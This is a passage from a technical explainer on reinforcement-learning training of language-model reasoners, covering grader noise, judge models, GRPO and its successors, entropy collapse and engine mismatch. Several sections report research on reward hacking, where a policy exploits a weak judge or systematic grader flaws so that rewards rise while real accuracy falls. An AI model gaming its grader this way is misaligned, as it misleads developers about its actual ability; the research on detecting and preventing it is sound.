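In the example, $J$ is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. When the model solves 2% of its problems, a right answer scores on average 0.83 above the mean and a wrong one 0.017 below it. With a perfect grader, the figures would be 0.98 and 0.02. The grader's errors weaken the signal by 15% but don't change its direction. Wrong answers are so much more common than right ones that they make up most of the rewarded answers, even though each one is unlikely to be rewarded.

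*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this quantity, $J$, as the basis for a theory of training. If $J$ is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as training continues, and grading errors mainly affect how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information. If $J$ is below zero, the share of wrong answers grows until they dominate.

These are averages, and an individual group of rollouts can still push the model in the wrong direction. When the model solves 2% of problems, a group of 16 rollouts has a 72% chance of containing no right answer. The grader then has a 56% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer, in which case the update reinforces a mistake. If the accepted mistakes have nothing in common, their effects largely cancel out over thousands of problems.

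### Random errors and exploitable ones

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the grader accepts every wrong answer with a particular feature, such as a confident closing sentence, and that 5% of wrong answers have it. The error rates are the same, and $J$ is still 0.85. But wrong answers with the feature earn a reward every time, whereas right answers earn one only 90% of the time. Random errors weaken the training signal, but this error steers training towards the feature instead of correctness. The feature becomes more common, and the false-positive rate rises.

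Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors on programming problems. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 simple Python tasks, each with three unit tests, and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they sampled 16 rollouts for each problem and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result in the group. They then measured the share of unit tests the model passed on 90 other problems, using correct grades. The untrained model passed 48.7% of them.

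| Groups with inverted results | $J$ | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 59.9% |

The results fit the theory fairly well. The model lost only about 2 points when 30% of the groups had inverted results, and it did much worse as $J$ approached zero. Even at 50%, it improved on its starting score, probably because the researchers did not corrupt the part of the reward that penalized responses without a properly marked block of code. The small differences at the top of the table are within the uncertainty. In a separate comparison at two fixed points late in training, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

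Inverting the results of a whole group is a mild kind of error, however. It reverses the sign of each rollout's advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than the others for the same problem. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2q)$ times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as $q$ is below one half. Errors that hit only some rollouts can change which ones look best within the group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the best score fell to 86.4%, and it fell to 85.4% when they inverted individual test results. They ran most of these comparisons only once or twice, but a second model, the 9-billion-parameter GLM4, also did worse with errors in individual rollouts or tests.

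Noise had even less effect in a preliminary experiment on science questions. Qwen3 scored 60.0% on GPQA Diamond after training with correct grades and 60.3% after training with 30% noise. The researchers left out mathematics, where earlier studies had reported mixed effects of noise on Qwen models, including improvement from incorrect rewards.

These errors were all random and drawn afresh each time the model attempted a problem, so it had no consistent mistake to exploit. Plesner and colleagues came closer to testing consistent errors when they replaced the unit tests with judge models. The judge received the model's code and a test, and predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, about 3 points below the result with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%,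 while the rewards from the judge kept rising.

Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one also accepted more failures. Rewards rose while scores fell, as would be expected if the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers trained with each judge only once and didn't identify a specific trick. But the 4-billion-parameter judge did far more damage than random errors did at any rate up to 30%.

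*From Accuracy to Robustness* found the same problem in mathematics. Judge models graded a fixed set of answers more accurately than rules did, but they were easier to exploit during training, which inflated the rewards without a matching improvement in the policy. High accuracy on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against, because training shifts the answers towards those the judge overrates.

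*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such systematic errors by building them into the grader. In one set of experiments, the grader wrongly accepted answers that showed a particular behavior, such as using a certain word. The damage depended mainly on how common the behavior was before training and how well it agreed with the true reward. Rewarding a behavior does no harm if the model never produces it, and may do little harm if the behavior usually accompanies right answers.

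In another set, the grader accepted numerical answers within an interval around the correct one. By the end of training, almost all of the model's wrong answers fell inside the interval, so the grader accepted them. Results were worse when the interval covered only one side of the correct answer, particularly for a model called OLMo. This interval was half as wide, but it pushed the model consistently towards answers that were too high or too low. Average error rates at the start of training would not have revealed the difference.

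The evidence so far on whether models learn to exploit weak unit tests is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), researchers trained models from three families against test suites that let some wrong programs through. The share of such programs drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. One plausible reason is that each problem's tests miss different mistakes, so the model has no single trick to learn. However, close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in certain tasks, so a developer could fix the tests for those tasks first.

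Based on its results, *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using a rule wherever it accepts nearly all right answers and few wrong ones. Where no such rule exists, the paper recommends combining rules with a model, which recovers some of the right answers that a rule would reject. It also recommends judges that classify an answer directly over ones that write out text before giving a verdict, because direct classifiers proved much harder to exploit.

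That last recommendation conflicts with DeepSeek's prompt, which asks for an analysis before the verdict. It also seems to conflict with a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which found, according to Plesner and colleagues, that reasoning models make better judges than models that don't reason. Both findings could be true if reasoning helps a judge evaluate ordinary answers but also gives the policy more ways to mislead the judge. In that case, a written analysis would suit one-off data selection better than a long training run.

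### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many requests have no single correct answer. For these, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a judge mark the response on each one. The reward combines the marks into a single score. Plesner and colleagues note that developers have used this approach in areas such as finance and law.

They also point out that each criterion in a rubric works like a unit test. Their experiments with judges show that a capable judge can come close to real tests but a weak one can ruin the training, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from rubric grading. The comparison is loose because predicting whether code passes a test is more precise than deciding whether legal advice is thorough, and the errors may follow different patterns. Rubrics are also hard to design, and a judge can't reliably reward qualities it fails to recognize.

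Another approach does away with the judge and uses the policy's own probabilities. It requires a reference answer for each question, but no way to check other answers against it. The policy first writes its reasoning. The software then appends the reference answer and records the probability that the policy assigns to each of its tokens. If these probabilities are high, the reasoning has made the reference answer more predictable, so it earns a high reward. In symbols, the reward for reasoning $z$ on question $x$ with reference answer $y^*$ is based on

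$$P(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The method has to combine the token probabilities into one number, and the choice of average greatly affects how much that number rises when the reasoning improves. Suppose a reference answer has four tokens. Three are easy to predict, with a probability of 0.95 each, and the fourth, which contains the substance, has a probability of only 0.05. Good reasoning might raise the fourth to 0.5. The ordinary average then rises only from 0.73 to 0.84, even though the key token became ten times more likely, and it would rise even less in a longer answer with more easy tokens. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four probabilities and takes the fourth root, rises from 0.46 to 0.81.

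*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference affects training. In its experiments, models trained with RLPR, an earlier method that uses the ordinary average, came to produce short, repetitive reasoning. A policy can score well on the easy tokens with almost no reasoning, so longer reasoning earns little extra reward. The paper's method, NRT, gives more weight to tokens that the model finds hard to predict without reasoning. It also gives no credit to reasoning that does no better than having none.

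They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and compared the results with those of supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows five of their nine tests.

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | DROP | TruthfulQA | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.0 | 17.8 | 36.7 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| RLPR | 65.0 | 27.8 | 32.5 | 45.6 | 61.3 |
| NRT, best version | 76.0 | 30.7 | 52.2 | 46.1 | 59.0 |

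The paper gives overall averages of 46.0, 50.8 and 56.2, but the nine scores in its table average 43.3, 48.8 and 54.5. The order is the same and the gaps are similar. NRT raised scores most on mathematics and on DROP, whose questions require some calculation or counting over a passage of text. It barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, or on instruction following. Some of the improvement in mathematics may simply come from teaching the model to reason before it answers, since the supervised version had no separate reasoning to learn from.

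*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both probability-based methods and conventional graders. On seven tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model averaged 40.9%. Training raised this to 52.6% with a matching rule, 52.0% with a judge model and 53.6% with RLPR. Another probability-based method, VeriFree, reached only 49.4%. At this scale, a policy's own probabilities can evidently replace a grader with little loss.

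Long reasoning is more of a problem. Kao and colleagues found that as reasoning grew longer, the rewards for reasoning that led to right and wrong answers moved closer together, and rewards within each group of rollouts differed less. Training depends on those differences, so the training signal weakens as the model learns to reason at length. One possible cause is that a long chain of thought commits the model to a conclusion, and the probabilities then reflect agreement with that chain rather than whether the chain is sound.

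The remedy has two parts. Before generating any rollouts, the method estimates how uncertain the model is when it answers each question directly, and drops more of the questions with high uncertainty, which are more prone to the problem. When the rollouts in a group are all long and have nearly identical rewards, it penalizes the longer ones. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, this raised the average over the seven tests from RLPR's 56.2% to 58.0%, and after 320 updates it had used 62% fewer tokens than RLPR. But the score on GPQA Diamond fell by 2.7 points, possibly because some difficult science questions need the long reasoning that the method discourages.

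Almost all of this evidence comes from tests whose answers a program can check. It shows that probability-based rewards can teach a model to reason without a grader, but it doesn't show much about whether they improve advice, essays or plans. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did test open-ended requests, and reports a 30% gain on the WildBench benchmark from rewarding the structure of the reasoning, without reference answers.

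## Turning grades into weight updates

A grade is one number for a whole rollout, but the update has to change billions of weights. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its main successors build on REINFORCE, a simple rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a rollout and $r(y)$ for its reward. The policy writes $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so its average reward on the problem is

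$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, written $\nabla_\theta J$. This is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. Nobody can compute it from the sum directly, because the sum covers every possible rollout. But the weights affect only the probabilities, not the rewards, and a standard identity, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, turns the gradient into an average over rollouts that the policy itself produces:

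$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

A few sampled rollouts are then enough for an estimate. For each one, the software computes the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more probable, then multiplies it by the reward. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum with one term per token, and the same reward multiplies every term.

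*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses this multiplier to compare training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, it is 1 for every example. When developers keep only correct solutions, as in STaR (Zelikman and colleagues), it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To make wrong answers less likely directly, the multiplier has to be negative for them. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward achieves this. It doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1, whatever the weights are:

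$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time. Without a baseline, nearly every rollout gets a push of 1, and it takes a very large sample for most of these pushes to cancel out. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct rollout gets 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage.

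### Sixteen rollouts for one problem

GRPO uses the group's own average reward as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. If a share $p$ of the rollouts have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

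Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
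| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a strong push upwards, and a lone failure gets an equally strong push downwards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these lopsided groups more influence. It raises the total upward push from a group with one success from 23% to 48% of that from an evenly split group. Lambert points out that lopsided groups may carry valuable information, since they include problems the model has only just begun to solve. However, a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

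When 0 or 16 rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing, however much computation went into the attempts. (R1-Zero's reward for using tags is a partial exception. If all 16 answers were wrong but only some had the tags, the update would teach the format, but no mathematics.)

### Reusing rollouts

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

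$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The numerator is the token's probability under the current weights, and the denominator is its probability when the policy sampled it. At the first update the ratio is 1, and GRPO reduces to the policy gradient with a baseline. If a token later becomes 1.5 times as probable, new samples from the same context would contain it 1.5 times as often, so the update multiplies its contribution by 1.5.

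This correction becomes unreliable when the two policies drift far apart. GRPO therefore borrows a safeguard called clipping from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, it maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30 when sampled. Once updates raise it above 0.36, the expression stays flat as the probability rises, so the token contributes no gradient. In a wrong rollout, the same token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.24.

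Clipping stops the push on a token only when its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of a token in a correct rollout from 0.30 to 0.20, that token still gets pushed up. A token's probability can also pass its limit, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can move it further.

For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which puts the limits on the probability ratio at −9 and 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit had no effect, and a token could become eleven times as probable before its gradient disappeared. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower $\varepsilon$ can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

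### The KL penalty and a real run

The last part of GRPO is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. It's named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Both probabilities refer to the same token in the same context. The estimate is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. GRPO subtracts this penalty from the clipped expression above, written $C_{i,t}$ here, and averages the result over the $T_i$ tokens of rollout $i$:

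$$L_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\right)$$

The complete objective is the expected average of these values over the group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \cdots + L_G}{G}\right]$$

Dividing by $T_i$ gives every rollout equal weight, which later affects how long responses become. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

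DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions per update | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 16, or 512 per update |
| Sampling temperature | 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged |
| Learning rate, which scales each change to the weights | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.001 |
| Replacement of the reference model | Every 400 updates |
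| Total updates | 10,400 |

The run made 16 updates on each batch of rollouts, so it needed only 650 rounds of sampling. The last update in each round used rollouts from a policy 15 updates old.

The KL penalty in this run was weak. If the policy makes a token twice as probable as the reference does, the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 0.001 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.0005. An advantage of 1.73 pushes more than 3,000 times as hard. Replacing the reference every 400 updates loosened the constraint further. DeepSeek did this to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of updates.

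Some developers leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty isn't needed. Tang and colleagues used an even smaller coefficient, 0.0001, in the first stage of training Ring-2.5-1T-Zero and removed the penalty in the second.

### One grade for thousands of tokens

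Credit assignment means working out which parts of a rollout earned its reward. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage instead of attempting this. In the earlier example, the update therefore penalizes the factorization of 289 as much as the wrong answer, 144.

Useful steps can still gain overall. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, a useful step that appears in all 4 and in 2 of the wrong ones gets a total push of 4 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +5.8. A mistake that appears in 6 wrong rollouts and no correct ones gets −3.5, and an opening sentence that appears in all 16 gets zero. Real rollouts rarely repeat the same text in the same context, so useful steps are separated from mistakes less cleanly than this. The separation depends on similar steps using many of the same weights, and it takes many rollouts.

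Long reasoning makes the problem harder. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, whether the rollout has 100 tokens or 10,000, and more of the tokens in a long rollout have no effect on the outcome.

One alternative is to grade each step of the reasoning. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues explain that each token then receives credit only for the grades that come after it, so a later mistake isn't rewarded for an earlier success. But someone has to supply those grades, and a policy can exploit a learned model that grades steps just as it can exploit one that grades answers.

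### PPO and its value network

PPO handles credit assignment with a second network, called a value network or critic, which reads an unfinished rollout and predicts its final reward. Suppose the predicted reward rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the model finds the factorization of 289, then falls to 0 when it reports 144. PPO uses these changes to assign credit to the factorization and blame to the final answer.

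In symbols, let $V_t$ be the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward for that token, which is zero until the end of the rollout. The change at token $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$. PPO usually combines these changes by a method called generalized advantage estimation, shown here without discounting of later rewards:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

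The setting $\lambda$ controls how much later changes in the predicted reward count toward $A_t$. Only the next change counts when $\lambda$ is 0, while at 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and $A_t$ becomes the final reward minus $V_t$. This resembles GRPO's advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation, except that PPO has a separate baseline for each token and GRPO has one for the whole group.

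DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but nearly matched it with $\lambda$ at 1.0.

The formula suggests why. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a change 100 tokens ahead counts for about 0.6% of its full value (0.95¹⁰⁰). The final grade therefore has almost no direct effect on the early tokens of a long rollout. Their advantages depend instead on the value network's predictions, which are hard to get right because a reasoning model often revises or abandons what it wrote earlier. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the final grade count in full for every token, but gives up most of the token-by-token credit that the value network was meant to provide.

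So GRPO's advantage over PPO in this test was mainly practical, because it needs no value network, which is usually about as large as the policy, and no tuning of $\lambda$. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explains that the usual PPO setup for human preferences has four models, which are the policy, the reward model, the value network and the reference. DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning replaces the reward model with a program that assigns the grades, and the value network with the group average. Raschka also describes a team that got better and longer reasoning from ordinary PPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

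PPO may also discourage long reasoning because it usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward.

### Rare tokens and the clipping limit

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it loses its gradient. For a token at 90%, the limit is 108%, which it can never reach. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

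Some of these rare tokens matter a lot for reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" as examples. They often mark where reasoning could change direction, but MiniMax's base model seldom produced them. After the first update on a batch, their ratios tended to exceed the limit, so they contributed nothing to the remaining updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so most of the training signal for these words was lost.

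**DAPO** raises only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it could push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero and leave the model with fewer options. DAPO also discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. At a pass rate of 5%, filling a batch of 32 questions takes about 57 groups of 16 rollouts, and at 1% it takes about 215. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling adds less time than it seems to, because the longest few responses usually determine how long generation takes. The model reached the same score sooner with the filter than without it.

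The DAPO team started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used in one of its zero RL experiments. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, well below DeepSeek's 47%. The team's full method reached 50% in half as many updates as DeepSeek had used. Raising the clipping limit added 2 points, and discarding uninformative groups, the last change, added 8. The other gains came from a token-level loss and better treatment of overlong responses. The team added the changes one after another, so the gain measured for each might have been different in another order. A 2-point gain on a 30-question exam is also weak evidence for the higher limit. The evidence for discarding uninformative groups is stronger, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on that method.

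**CISPO** (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), MiniMax's algorithm, never removes a token's gradient. It limits the ratio and uses the result only as a weight on the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\text{sg}\left(\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\right) A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means the software treats the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. A token whose weight is far above the limit still contributes to the update, but with its weight capped. This biases the gradient slightly, but lets the model keep learning from the rare words. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many updates. MiniMax still used CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that compared recent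 algorithms and found that CISPO performed best in long training.

**GSPO** (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that correcting with ratios works only as an average over many samples. GRPO has just one sampled token at each position, so its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. They also argue that if the grade applies to the whole response, the correction should too. GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

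$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Averaging over thousands of tokens keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. When a response's $s_i$ passes the limit, none of its tokens contribute to the gradient.

Suppose a correct response of 10,000 tokens contains the word "Wait", whose probability has risen from 1% to 3% since sampling, while the other tokens haven't changed. The algorithms treat the word as follows:

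| Algorithm | Upper limit | Ratio | Effect on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | No gradient |
| DAPO | 1.28 | 3 | No gradient |
| GRPO, R1's $\varepsilon$ = 10 | 11 | 3 | Gradient with weight 3 |
| CISPO, Tang and colleagues' limit | 5 | 3 | Gradient with weight 3 |
| GSPO | 1.0004 | 1.0001 | Gradient with weight 1.0001 |

DAPO's higher limit makes no difference here, while R1's very loose clipping has the same effect as CISPO. GSPO also keeps the word, but only because the response is long. In a shorter response of 1,000 tokens, the same change would give a ratio of 1.0011, and GSPO would exclude the whole response from the update.

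In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GSPO trained more efficiently than GRPO even though it removed about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. It was also more stable on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks (experts) for each token. After a single update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10% of the experts active for the same response had changed, and the token ratios fluctuated sharply. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that recorded which experts were active during sampling and reused them in training.

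However, using the new ratio as a correction may contribute little to GSPO's success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same kind with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, kept the clipping both times, and found that the learning curves mostly overlapped. That makes sense if the weights are as close to 1 as Zheng and colleagues' limits imply. The benefit would then come from dropping whole responses that have drifted too far. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), GSPO's single ratio hides differences between tokens, and its tight limits can slow learning.

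A newer algorithm, DPPO, limits the difference between a token's old and new probabilities instead of their ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with ratios using two examples. A token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, although its probability has barely changed. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the usual limits, although the model's behavior has changed noticeably. The paper's own algorithm, DRPO, also limits the difference but replaces the sudden cutoff with a gradual one. The push shrinks as a token approaches the limit and reverses beyond it. Yao and colleagues found that this made training more stable and efficient.

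### Speed against stability

Most of these papers test a new algorithm against older ones chosen by its inventors. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms they had not invented (GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO) on a 104-billion-parameter base model, using the same data and learning rate. CISPO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The three ranked in the same order for instability. CISPO was the most prone to entropy collapse, in which the model's choices narrow until its rollouts are nearly identical.

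Tang and colleagues attribute both effects to the stronger push on rare tokens. A base model is at first unlikely to write the words that lead to careful reasoning, so amplifying them helps it solve its first hard problems. With CISPO and DAPO, the share of groups in which every rollout failed fell faster than with GRPO, leaving more groups to learn from. But the push also amplifies rare tokens that appeared in a correct rollout by chance.

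GSPO kept entropy high, but responses barely got longer, so Tang and colleagues concluded that it's a poor choice for teaching a base model to reason. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team, because they started from a model that had already had a cold start. GSPO may suit a model that can already reason at length, while CISPO suits one that still has to learn how. For the trillion-parameter run, Tang and colleagues used CISPO's approach, with an upper limit of 5 and no lower limit, and added other safeguards to keep training stable.

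## Keeping long runs stable, and what more compute buys

A run can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose its gains within a few dozen more. Besides the reward, developers therefore watch mainly the policy's entropy, its response length and the numerical gap between the outputs of the programs that run the model.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices of next token are:

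$$H = -\sum_j \pi_\theta(j)\,\log \pi_\theta(j)$$

The sum runs over every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and developers average the result over many positions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.056.

Some decline in entropy is normal, because training makes successful choices more probable, but in a collapse entropy falls close to zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this mainly to tokens with positive advantages. The policy samples probable tokens often, and each time one appears in a correct rollout, the update makes it even more probable.

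Collapse limits further gains because nearly identical rollouts tend to earn the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. It also weakens the gradient. The network gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. As a token's logit rises, its log probability rises at a rate of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That rate is 0.5 for a token at 50% but only 0.01 for a token at 99%. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient.

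Cui and colleagues proposed a direct link between entropy and performance in 2025. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives their fitted formula, in which $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

According to this formula, performance rises only as entropy falls, so it can't exceed $b - a$, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. But *Revisiting Entropy* found that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy fell almost identically in both, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other tests. Although very low entropy is a reason to worry about a run, high entropy doesn't guarantee that the run is learning anything useful.

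One remedy is DAPO's higher clipping limit, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise more in each update. *Revisiting Entropy* instead adjusts the weight of tokens with positive advantages. A more direct fix is to reward entropy itself, but this can raise it too far. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), plain GRPO collapsed, while adding an entropy bonus caused an "entropy explosion" that made the policy unstable.

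### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most large runs generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both engines load the same weights, but they don't assign exactly the same probabilities to the same tokens.

The difference comes from rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If a program adds 1 to 256 in this format, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again changes nothing. If it first adds the two 1s together, it gets 258. The engines do their additions in different orders to suit their own hardware optimizations, so small discrepancies appear throughout the network. (Software often keeps running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.)

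*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to an AIME problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine produced "that", while the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. Most tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both engines. In another experiment, the average gap was also small, but the probabilities of the most extreme tokens differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

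Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why rare tokens are the most exposed. Let $p$ be a token's probability in the training engine and $q$ its probability in the inference engine. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, the ratio is only 1.02 for a token with $p$ = 99%, but 2.98 for a token with $p$ = 1%. The tokens that CISPO and DAPO are designed to amplify, such as "Wait" and "However", start out rare, so their ratios are the least reliable.

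Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculations in all later layers. In one such model, Yu and colleagues found that $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. A few extreme tokens can therefore dominate an update that uses the exact ratio as a correction.

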